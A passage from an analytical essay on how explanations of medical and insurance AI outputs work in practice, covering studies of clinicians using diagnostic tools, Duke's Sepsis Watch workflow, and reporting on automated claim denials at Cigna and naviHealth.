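Most of the optometrists (54%) liked the scorecard best, and 31% preferred the three inputs. Only 2% preferred the recommendation alone, although the optometrists were fastest and followed the fewest wrong recommendations with that version. The people in the meal experiment also gave their worst ratings to the designs that protected them best.

Gomez and colleagues chose the cases so that the AI alone would be right in exactly 80% of them. They emphasise that this is well above the accuracy of any group of optometrists with help, but the comparison makes the AI look better than it is. On a larger set of patients, the neural network was right 77% of the time, but mostly because it recognised people who did not need surgery. It identified only 35% of those who needed an operation within three months, compared with 69% for the scorecard, which was right 71% of the time overall.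 A clinic that removed the optometrist to gain accuracy could miss most of its urgent patients.

*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI for glaucoma* (2025), the journal version of the study, concludes that explanations left optometrists less certain about when to trust the AI. The "knowledge imbalance" in the title may be the reason. The optometrists had a median of nine years' experience with eyes but little experience of predicting who will need surgery, and the three inputs were already on the screen among the test results. Learning that nerve fibre thickness mattered most did not help them judge whether it should have. Specialists may have trouble with explanations too. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect the speed and accuracy of ophthalmologists, the eye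 doctors who would receive such referrals, and treats lost efficiency as one of the dangers.

### A box on an X-ray

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with a simulated AI assistant. They looked at each X-ray for as long as they liked before opening the advice. The advice came with either a "local" explanation, which drew a box around the suspicious area, or a "global" one, which showed similar X-rays from earlier patients.

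When the advice was correct, as it was in three quarters of cases, physicians who saw the box made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, and those who saw similar images did so 85.3% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The box also shortened the time physicians spent on the advice, and they agreed with the AI more quickly whether it was right or wrong.

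Over all eight cases, the box produced about 7% more correct diagnoses than the similar images did, which does not support the researchers' worry that it encourages people to trust the AI without checking. If the box's small disadvantage with wrong advice were real, the similar images would be the better choice only for an AI that was wrong more than three quarters of the time. The larger problem is that neither explanation protected many physicians from wrong advice. A box shows where the AI found something, and a physician can confirm at a glance that there is a shadow in it, but the box doesn't help them judge whether the shadow is pneumonia.

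This experiment shows that a box is quicker and more persuasive than a set of similar images. But it also had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that either is better than a diagnosis alone.

### Explanations that doctors could use

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from research on diagnosing skin disease. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same kinds of help on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* lists the versions: a diagnosis with the AI's confidence, similar images, a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, and a plain-language explanation written by a language model.

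The AI's help made people more accurate and narrowed the gap in accuracy between skin tones. Xu writes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". With the language model's explanations, members of the public became more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they simply believed the AI more. Experienced physicians benefited whether the AI was right or wrong.

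A justification for a wrong diagnosis can help a physician find the AI's mistake. If the text mentions a scaly, raised border, she can look for one in the photograph, and if the border is smooth, she knows the AI made a mistake. People in the maze experiment used a line that ran through a wall in much the same way. A person who doesn't know what a scaly border would signify can't make this check and can tell only that the text sounds medical.

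The result for the public also affects doctors' time. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive with misplaced certainty they got from an AI, which the doctor has to correct before reaching the real diagnosis.

Dermatologists have also worked with explanations modelled on their own reasoning, in which the system marks a region of a mole and describes what is suspicious about it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, adding these explanations to the system's help made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. In a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy improved too.

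So explanations can help clinicians. Unlike the list of three inputs in the glaucoma study, the dermatology explanations described things the reader could see in the picture and knew how to interpret. That isn't always enough, because most of the physicians in the chest X-ray study were radiologists who could see the shadow and knew what shadows mean, and wrong advice still misled them. The box left the interpretation to them, whereas a dermatologist-like explanation names the feature that is supposed to justify the diagnosis, which gives the reader a specific claim to reject. This may explain the difference, but nobody has tested it by giving both kinds of explanation to the same doctors for the same images. Explanations are also easier to check when the diagnosis is made from a photograph, because all the evidence is on the screen. A physician on a ward might have to walk to another room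 to check one line of an explanation.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians usually put accuracy before explanations when researchers ask them. Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses working in Australian intensive care, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They showed the staff a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three main factors behind each warning. For one patient, two explanation methods disagreed. The main factor from one method matched the vital sign that later set off the ward's alarm, but none of the factors from the other did. The staff were not much troubled by contradictory explanations.

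Participants tolerated this partly because of how they use warnings. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation would prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it along with everything else they knew. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, since it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. Staff respond to this kind of warning by examining the patient, which gives them better evidence than the explanation could. If the warning is mistaken, they have made an unnecessary trip to the bedside. A recommended dose has no such check built in. One senior doctor made the same distinction, and would trust the tool to list which patients to see first but not to choose a drug or its dose.

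The interviews are limited because the researchers chose only cases in which the warning was correct, so participants never had to use an explanation to recognise a false warning. The interviews therefore show only that participants tolerated bad explanations when the prediction was good. Participants were also sitting at a computer with no patients waiting.

Twelve participants said they would trust a system more if it agreed with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred one method's factors because they fitted what he already believed about the patient. This makes explanations a weak safeguard, because if a clinician accepts an explanation because it matches her view, it won't help her notice when she and the system are making the same mistake.

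Seven of the 14 wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was. Ten asked for information they could act on, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate. They gave length of stay as an example of a useless reason, since everyone knows that patients who stay longer run more risks. They thought junior staff would need explanations most and that the need would fade as people got to know a tool. This fits poorly with the dermatology results. If beginners are the most likely to read explanations and the least able to judge them, explanations may mislead the people who ask for them.

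In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have long printed an automatic diagnosis, and most of the clinicians did not trust it. Several recalled being told, at different stages of their careers, to ignore it. But ignoring it is not always easy. One junior doctor recalled being terrified by a printout that reported a major heart attack she could not find in the trace.

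Most of the 23 did not mind whether they could understand a future AI system as long as it was highly accurate. They also said that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output. One emergency doctor, who signs off other people's ECGs, wanted "to know less" in practice because there was already too much to deal with. A few disagreed because they wanted to know a system's weaknesses or to reassure patients that they understood the machines.

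These clinicians liked one form of explanation, an ECG with the important parts in colour, which they could take in quickly. One said that seeing part of the trace highlighted automatically adds weight to whatever the system concludes. He meant this as praise, but it also describes how coloured patches misled people into agreeing that Waldo was absent. Another worried that highlighting one part of the trace would make him neglect the rest.

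A doctor in a resuscitation room can reasonably prefer an accurate system to one that explains its decisions. But she can't establish its accuracy there, any more than she can study its reasons. Someone else has to test its accuracy beforehand on patients like hers, and keep testing it as the patients and the software change. Clinicians who say they don't need explanations are in effect relying on that testing.

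### Five years with a clot detector

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records of what radiologists did over several years, whereas experiments last an hour or less and interviews record what people expect to do. A large American hospital system introduced software that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The researchers compared the software's output with the radiologists' reports for 117,063 scans, about half from before the software was introduced.

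When the software finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. The alert contains the image in which the software found the clot, with a heat map over the suspicious area. Like the box on the chest X-ray, the heat map shows where to look. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had already opened the scan, and the radiologist responded within a median of four minutes.

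Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with the software in 97% of scans in which it found no clot and 84% of those in which it found one. Agreement about negative scans hardly changed, but the share of reported clots that radiologists rejected fell from about 30% in the first year to about 12% by the second, then stayed roughly level.

One reading is that the radiologists saw what happened to patients whose scans the software had flagged, learned that it was usually right, and rejected fewer of its flags. The other is that they stopped looking as critically at scans that arrived with an orange alert. Both fit the numbers, but they have opposite consequences. Of 100 flagged scans, radiologists would reject 30 in the first year and 12 in the second. If 12 of the 100 are false alarms, the radiologists were dismissing 18 real clots in the first year and had learned to stop by the second.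 If 30 are false alarms, they were reporting 18 clots that don't exist by the second year, and those patients may take blood thinners they don't need.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that the hospital's incentives may have contributed, because a radiologist who wrongly overrules the software may face a claim for a missed diagnosis. Radiologists also have a medical reason to avoid missing a clot, since more than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. An unsure radiologist could therefore sensibly accept a doubtful flag, even if they had learned nothing about the software and were still thinking for themselves. The vendor also improved the alert and its place in the reading software during these years, which may have changed how people responded to it.

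Some details favour one reading or the other, but none is conclusive. Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags at night and 18.5% by day. Deference caused by tiredness or thin staffing might produce such a gap, but it could also be due to chance. The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of flags to rejecting none, which looks like deference but would also happen if the software made few mistakes and most radiologists saw only a few flags a year. The most sceptical radiologists, those at the 95th percentile, rejected about 65% of flags at first, 30% by the second year and about 50% by the fifth, so some seem to have become more critical again.

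The researchers could also tell when a radiologist had moved the cursor over the image in the alert, a rough sign of interest in the software's evidence. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts agreed with 81% of the flags, those who did it for 26% agreed with 91%, and those who did it for 45% agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the software and relied on their own reading, while the last group examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, people who ignore an explanation and people who study it can disagree with the software equally often, and a manager who sees only the rate can't tell them apart. But cursor movement is a weaker measure than eye tracking, because a radiologist can look at an image without pointing at it.

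Later scans might show whether the software or the radiologist had been right. Twenty-six patients had another scan within 30 days after the radiologist rejected the software's flag. On that scan, the software and the radiologist agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. The group is small, and it is unusual because doctors tend to repeat a scan when a patient is still unwell. A clot on the second scan may also have formed after the first.

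Death rates and the overall rate of diagnosis stayed about the same after the software arrived, which is reassuring but consistent with both readings. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more flags in every 100 changes the diagnosis in only about 2% of all scans. The monthly rate of diagnosis ranged from 7% to 14%, so a change that small could go unnoticed. The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis also stayed close to 3.6 hours, but most of that is probably waiting, so radiologists could have spent more or less time looking at flagged scans without noticeably changing the average.

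To distinguish learning from deference, the hospital would need a judgement that the software had not influenced. Experts could reread a sample of flagged scans from the first and third years without seeing the alert or the original report. If they found clots in most of the scans where the first-year radiologists had rejected the alert, the later agreement would be a sign of learning.

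## How does the division of work decide what can be explained?

The radiologists with the clot detector saw the software's output, examined the scan and wrote the report themselves. Many organisations divide these tasks among several people, so the person who sees the output may have no authority to act on it, and the person who decides may never see the screen where an explanation would appear.

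### A nurse, a tablet and a telephone

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina divided the work this way in November 2018, when it introduced Sepsis Watch, a system that looks for early signs of sepsis in emergency patients. An earlier system had shown doctors pop-up warnings in the patient's electronic record. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that certain high-risk patients set off more than 100 of these a day and that staff cancelled 86% of the warnings. The hospital therefore had a nurse screen the new system's warnings before anyone interrupted a doctor.

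*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps from risk prediction to treatment. A neural network recalculates each patient's risk every hour from vital signs, test results, drugs and medical history. Separate software checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A tablet shows each patient as a coloured card, black for those who meet the criteria and red for those at high risk. A nurse on the rapid response team, which looks after patients throughout the hospital, carries the tablet. When a card turns black or red, the nurse telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient, who decides whether to treat for sepsis. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse uses the tablet to track the treatment, which has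 deadlines at three and six hours, and follows up on anything missing.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk, which together is roughly one every 70 minutes. The team had agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. The nurse has other duties, but she usually has time to read a patient's record before she calls, whereas the bank's reviewers had 18 seconds for each alert.

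The physician does not see the tablet, so the nurse's phone call is the only explanation the physician gets. A nurse interviewed for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) described a typical call. She gives her name, says that Mr Wallace in A-15 has come up as high risk and that he came in with a cough, notes that the physician has already ordered a lactate test and antibiotics, and asks whether the physician suspects sepsis.

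The cough and the lactate test come from the nurse's own reading of the record and may have had little to do with the score, so her summary could be quite unfaithful as an account of the model. It is still useful because the physician can check every item in it. The nurses began reading the record first to prepare for the questions physicians would ask, although the designers had not asked them to.

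A nurse can answer questions about the patient's symptoms, the results so far and the treatment still due. Some physicians also asked why the system rated a patient who did not look septic as high risk. The nurse can't answer that, because all she knows about the system's assessment is the colour of the card. Dina Sarro, one of the Duke nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

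One physician guessed that his own orders were prompting the nurse's calls. He told Sandhu and colleagues that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a Sepsis Watch nurse would call an hour later. His guess is plausible, because the model updates hourly and its inputs include things that clinicians do when they suspect an infection. If he was right, the score partly reflected his own suspicion, and he learned nothing new from the call. A feature attribution on the tablet might have shown the nurse that the call was unnecessary. The hospital took a simpler approach and stopped requiring calls about patients for whom the physician had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

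### Why Duke did without explanations

The team chose not to make the sepsis model interpretable. Experts often disagree about which patients have sepsis and do not fully understand how it develops, so it was unclear what a good explanation would look like. Hospitals also treat sepsis much the same way whatever its cause. Sendak and colleagues add that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how the tests work. Clinical leaders preferred a model that raised fewer false alarms to one they could interpret.

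If a physician would give the same treatment whatever the reason for a warning, knowing the reason can't change the treatment. But the physician first has to decide whether to treat at all, and only 20% of warnings were correct at the level where a card turned red. If that rate held, the warnings for five or six of the seven high-risk patients each day were false alarms, and knowing what had raised the scores might have helped physicians dismiss them sooner.

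The team instead worked to show that the model was accurate at Duke. They trained it on the hospital's own records and ran it on current patients for three months without alerting the nurses, while clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases. They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on prescription drug labels, that gives test results and warns that the model gives no reasons for high scores. The sheet explains the model in general rather than each decision.

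The nurses and emergency physicians had rarely worked together, so in the month before the launch the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between them. Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting work by students and trainees. An organisation that leaves out explanations to save money may therefore have to spend a lot on other ways of earning its staff's trust.

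Sendak and colleagues conclude that clinical decisions need explaining but a model's outputs do not, and that getting from an output to a decision takes considerable labour. At Duke, nurses did this work. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, describe it as repairing the social arrangements that the new system had disturbed. The nurses learned when physicians were busy and, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, judged their mood by asking how they were. They also waited to discuss several patients in one call and avoided calling just before a change of shift.

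The arrangement had drawbacks. Physicians told Sandhu and colleagues that the calls disrupted their work, especially when the nurse had nothing new to report. A nurse might have to wait an hour or two for a physician who was resuscitating someone. Some nurses also felt uncomfortable calling about high-risk patients with so little information, so they waited for more results that would help them explain the warning. This delay used up some of the time that the early warning was supposed to save.

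### How good is the evidence from Duke?

Most of these accounts come from the people who built Sepsis Watch. The 2019 paper draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist with independent funding, but its authors belonged to the team, and Duke had licensed the model to a company. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed seven physicians and eight nurses, four of whom had helped develop the system. The interviews include plenty of complaints, so they are probably a fair guide to how the work was done, but they are weaker evidence that patients benefited.

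Hospital managers said that the system had "dramatically improved" care, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the report by Elish and Watkins. Elish and Watkins wonder whether the phone calls helped simply by reminding physicians about sepsis. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the public record of Duke's trial, lists 32,003 patients in a single group and a plan to compare results before and after the launch. That design can't show whether any improvement came from the model, the phone calls or the tracking of treatment.

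A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management in the Intensive Care Unit*, credits the system with getting more patients treated on time. But the figures it quotes, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are the hospital's results from before the system was launched.

Duke still extended the system to its two community hospitals in June 2019, and Duke Health describes the same conversation between the response team and the bedside physician. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on patients from Summa Health, another hospital group. A hospital can adopt a model that passes such a test, but it would still need its own nurses to read the records and make the calls.

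### Three radiology departments

In radiology, the same person usually sees the output and makes the decision. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Each department used a different AI tool, all of them neural networks that had done well in published tests and provided no explanations for their results. The radiologists formed their own view first and then looked at the tool's result, which differed from theirs in most cases. Only the radiologists in the lung department regularly used the results.

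The lung radiologists were looking for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, on CT scans. The tool drew a circle wherever it had found one. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in on the scan, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared it with earlier scans. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another recognised that two circles marked normal bone that stuck out into the chest.

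Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning the ways experts relate a tool's claim to their own. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody learns why the tool drew the circle. The radiologist finds a separate reason to accept or reject it, such as "this is a piece of rib", and can give that reason to anyone who asks. The radiologist's decision can then be explained in Buijsman's sense, even though the tool's output cannot.

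These checks take extra time, though Lebovitz and colleagues did not report how much. One lung radiologist called them "worth the extra time", and another put a case aside and phoned a technician when the tool's results failed to load.

The breast radiologists rarely made such checks. Each of them read more than 100 patients' images a day, spending an average of less than three minutes on each patient. Another 30 seconds per patient would have added more than 50 minutes to the day. The tool marked many harmless specks of calcium, and the radiologists had learned to glance at its marks and dismiss them.

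The breast tool also gave less help with the hardest part of the job. Breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormal area was malignant than to find it, and a mark on the image showed them only where to look. For lung radiologists, the hard part was finding every nodule, so a circle on the image was useful to those who worried about missing one. They then judged each nodule by fairly clear criteria, such as its size and whether it had grown.

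In the third department, radiologists estimated the age of children's bones to see whether a child was developing normally. They compared one X-ray of the hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were more precise than the book's, but nobody could explain how it reached them. When the tool disagreed with them, the radiologists could only recheck the same X-ray against the same book, and they rarely changed their minds. Many of these disagreements may not have mattered, because treatment depends on whether a child's bone age is normal, and in published tests the tool agreed with radiologists on that more than 95% of the time.

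The bone radiologists wanted to know whether the tool relied on the fingers or the wrist, because they trusted the fingers more. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published material that the algorithm could produce a map of the areas that had mattered most, but the hospital's version did not include it. The radiologists lacked this explanation because of how someone had set up the product, and they had no way of knowing that the map was possible.

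Lebovitz and colleagues can't say whether the lung department made better diagnoses by using its tool, or whether the breast department made worse ones by ignoring its own, because they had no full record of what later happened to the patients.

### Which arrangements made the difference?

| | Sepsis Watch | Lung scans | Mammograms | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output | Nurse | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
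| When it reaches the person deciding | By phone, at any moment | After their own reading | After their own reading | After their own reading |
| Other evidence | Record for the nurse, patient for the physician | Many thin slices, earlier scans | Several views, earlier images, medical history | One X-ray and a book |
| Who can depart from it | Physician | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
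| Whose time it takes | Nurse's and physician's | Radiologist's | Radiologist's, under three minutes a patient | Radiologist's, among 40 to 50 other cases a day |

All the radiologists saw the output themselves, after their own reading, and were free to reject it, so these conditions can't explain why only one department used its tool. The other evidence available to the radiologists explains part of the difference, since a CT scan gives an unsure radiologist much more to look at than a single X-ray does. But mammograms also come in several views, and the breast radiologists still did not investigate, so time and the kind of help the tool offered probably mattered too. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest much the same factors. Because there were only three departments and they differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say which factor mattered most.

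At Duke, the trouble came from the conditions that the radiology departments shared. The physician who saw the patient did not see the output, which went to a nurse who could not see the patient. A list of attributions on the tablet would have reached the physician only if the nurse had read it out, and the nurse could not have judged whether "breathing rate" made sense for a patient two floors away who had just climbed off a stretcher. The same person would have needed to see both the list and the patient.

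Physicians also said that the call was useful only if it came after they had examined the patient and before they had recognised sepsis. Earlier than that, they couldn't judge the warning, and later they didn't need it, so a better explanation would not have helped at either time.

The nurses had no authority to diagnose or treat. One told Sandhu and colleagues that she did not argue if the physician was not worried about sepsis. This keeps the decision with the person who has the best evidence, but a nurse's careful reading of the record can end with a single "no" from a physician who is busy with someone else. The physician has the authority to depart from the output, but the nurse has more time to work out whether to do so.

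### Explaining as teamwork

When the knowledge needed to explain a decision is split between people, they may have to work out the explanation together. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a pump manufacturer that uses machine learning to spot unusual readings from its customers' pumps. The software flags a reading without identifying what is wrong. Neither data analysts nor service technicians could explain the flag alone, so the analysts work out which measurements caused it and the technicians judge whether those measurements indicate a fault or something rare but normal.

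Once people understand a flag, they add a rule to a second, simpler program, which can display the rule whenever it raises an alarm. The next explanation of that kind takes seconds. Suppose an analyst and a technician spend an hour together on one flag, and the new rule saves ten minutes on each later alarm of the same kind. After 12 alarms, the rule has saved as much time as the two of them spent. A bank could do something similar by having two reviewers thoroughly investigate one common type of false alert and then showing their conclusion on everyone's screen.

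Explanations only work if people have time to consider them. Herrmann argues that managers have to set aside time for this during ordinary work, and make clear when employees may look for an explanation and for how long. Some managers he encountered hoped to introduce AI as just another tool, with hardly any change to the organisation.

Herrmann's other case, a German car plant, shows how managers can separate the authority to adjust a system from knowledge of the machines. Software there warned of possible machine failures, and an operator had to inspect the machine after each warning, often finding nothing wrong. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, because they feared that operators would change the thresholds to avoid work. The operators objected that key users would not know the machines well enough. Both worries are reasonable, and Herrmann favours letting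 operators try changes that a team then reviews.

Herrmann based his account of the car plant on four in-depth interviews. People at both companies were still discussing some of the arrangements he describes, so the arrangements are proposals more than results. Maintenance also allows more time than fraud review, since replacing a worn part can often wait until the weekend.

### Showing what colleagues did

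A reviewer who can't meet his colleagues might still learn from their decisions. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) recommends "social transparency", which means showing, next to an AI's output, who did what with earlier outputs, when and why. The paper gives the example of an invented salesman called Aziz, whose software suggests a price and lists the main factors behind it, such as sales targets and what other clients pay. He offers that price, and the client walks out. With social transparency, he would have seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the software's price, and that a director had sold at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic.

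No feature attribution could have shown Aziz this, because the budget cuts were not in the model. The fraud analysts at the online retailer wanted something similar when they asked how the highlighted inputs fitted with past decisions. Ehsan and Riedl report a study in which such information helped people in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare to judge how far to trust the AI they used. Such information also helps when the model is completely opaque.

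The obvious objection is that writing down reasons takes time, and the reviewers who need them most have the least time to write them. A 20-second note on each of the bank's 12,000 daily alerts would take 240,000 seconds, more than the whole team's working day. If reviewers overrode the system on 5% of alerts and wrote notes only for those, the notes would take 12,000 seconds, a third of the team's spare time. Reading the notes would take additional time.

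Privacy is another problem. The notes would name colleagues and describe customers or patients to people who have nothing to do with their cases. A manager could also use them to rank reviewers by how often they depart from the system. Reviewers who expect this may write notes to protect themselves rather than to help the next person. Removing the names would reduce the risk, but readers would no longer know when a note came from a director, which is part of why it carries weight.

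People may also follow one another into a mistake. Suppose a model keeps flagging payments to one merchant, and reviewers have to decide whether the flags are false alarms. Each reviewer's own reading is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier reviewers decided but not why. As soon as one answer is ahead by two votes, a sensible reviewer will go along with it even if his own reading disagrees, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after him will do the same, so later votes add no information. The chance that the team settles on the wrong answer is

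0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16%

however many people join in. If 25 reviewers decided independently and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

This danger is a good reason to record why reviewers made each decision as well as what they decided. A reviewer who sees that the first two colleagues relied on the same mistaken phone number can discount both of their decisions. The software could also hide earlier decisions until the reviewer has made his own, but that would take longer, as it did in the alien experiment.

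### Who gets the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied the nurses at Duke, had earlier argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the machine can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, even if they had little control over the system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A lamp on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve had stuck open. Operators who took the unlit lamp to mean that the valve was closed received much of the blame.

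An explanation can make this worse for a reviewer who has no time to read it. The bank's reviewers spend 15 of their 18 seconds on the alert itself, which leaves time to read about 12 words. If the explanation is 40 words long and the clue to the error is in the last line, the reviewer will probably miss it. Months later, a checker who has an afternoon for the case will see from the record that the clue was on the screen when the reviewer clicked "approve", and may well conclude that the reviewer was careless. Without the explanation, the checker would have been more likely to ask why the bank gave the reviewer only 18 seconds.

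When the calls began, some physicians at Duke asked the nurses whether they had to do with lawsuits, because they feared that a patient they had decided not to treat might turn out to have sepsis. A call warns a physician without giving a reason that the physician can examine. The safest response for the physician is to treat everyone the system flags, but only 20% of the high-risk warnings were correct, so four patients would be treated unnecessarily for each one who needed it.

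Some blame of this kind is deserved. If a lung radiologist has the scan, the time and the authority to check a circle but doesn't, she is responsible for what she misses. Elish's argument applies when she lacks one of these, and then the people who set the threshold and the staffing should answer for the result. Sendak and colleagues accepted some of this responsibility at Duke by setting up an outside board to monitor safety, setting targets for improvement and discussing switching the system off if it missed those targets.

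To judge a reviewer fairly, an investigator needs to know the reviewer's working conditions as well as what was on the screen. For a claims doctor with a performance target, those conditions include how many cases were waiting that day and how much time the target allowed for each one.

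## Why are reasons hard to give in high-volume casework?

Offices that decide thousands of similar cases often can't explain an individual decision afterwards. The worker may never have formed a reason, nobody may have kept the reason, or standard wording may have replaced it. The person affected can rarely tell which happened, because all three lead to the same kind of short, general sentence in the letter. The way two US health insurers, Poland's job centres and Canada's immigration department organised their work helps explain how each failure arises.

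### Signing refusals in batches

Before an American health insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, one of its doctors has to review it. Cigna, one of the largest insurers, screens some claims with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on each claim for the patient's diagnosis. If so, Cigna pays automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a doctor in a batch with many others.

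Rucker, Miller and Armstrong obtained internal records for the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. They reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim and did not need to open the patient's file. At that speed, all the refusals took about 100 hours, and the roughly 60,000 claims that one doctor refused in a month would have taken 20 hours. The bank's fraud reviewers had 18 seconds per alert, 15 times as long.

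The software's output is easy to explain. "The diagnosis on your claim is not on our list for this test" would be a complete and faithful explanation, and a patient could then ask whether the clinic had entered the wrong code. But the letter to Nick van Terheyden, one of the patients in the article, said his blood test was not medically necessary, which implies that a doctor had considered whether he needed it. If the reporting is right, no doctor had, so a better method of explaining the software would not have supplied the missing judgement.

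Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told Becker's, a trade publication, that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". A former official who helped design the system told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Appeals were unlikely to expose the problem. According to former employees cited in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), the tests on the list typically cost a few hundred dollars, and Cigna knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

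Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims, including those for unpaid benefits, but let the rest continue. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Kisting-Leung et al. v. Cigna Corp. Joint Stipulation* (2026), and the parties had agreed to question its witnesses only once for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The allegation that doctors signed denials without reviewing them has still not gone to trial.

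### A target for keeping to the estimate

naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, manages care after a hospital stay for private Medicare plans, which mostly cover older Americans. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Ross and Herman, reporting for the health news site STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. The tool's estimate for her was 16.6 days. Two days before the insurer refused further payment, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria.

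Someone did write down a reason in Walter's case. But an estimate based on similar patients shows how long they usually stay, while a checker would want to know whether Walter herself could walk, dress and manage her pain.

naviHealth's case managers were in a position to know such things, but their employer gave them a strong incentive to stay close to the estimate. In 2022 it told them to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%, according to STAT's documents as summarised by the AI Incident Database. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an entry describing the STAT series, adds that staff risked losing their jobs if they did not comply.

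One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours. The award entry describes the target as overall, so shorter stays could presumably offset a long one. Suppose a case manager has 100 patients, each with an estimate of 16.6 days. The estimates total 1,660 days, and she can exceed that by 16.6 days and still meet the target. If one patient needed three more weeks, she would miss it, however good the reasons, unless other patients went home early.

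UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool was merely a guide, and told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict for coverage determinations, which it bases on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. But a tool that is officially a guide can still determine the outcome of most cases if employees are afraid to depart from it. The written reason would then cite the criteria and omit the target. A feature attribution might show that Walter's age lowered her estimate by two days, but it would not show that her case manager had no days to spare under the target, because the target is not an input to the model.

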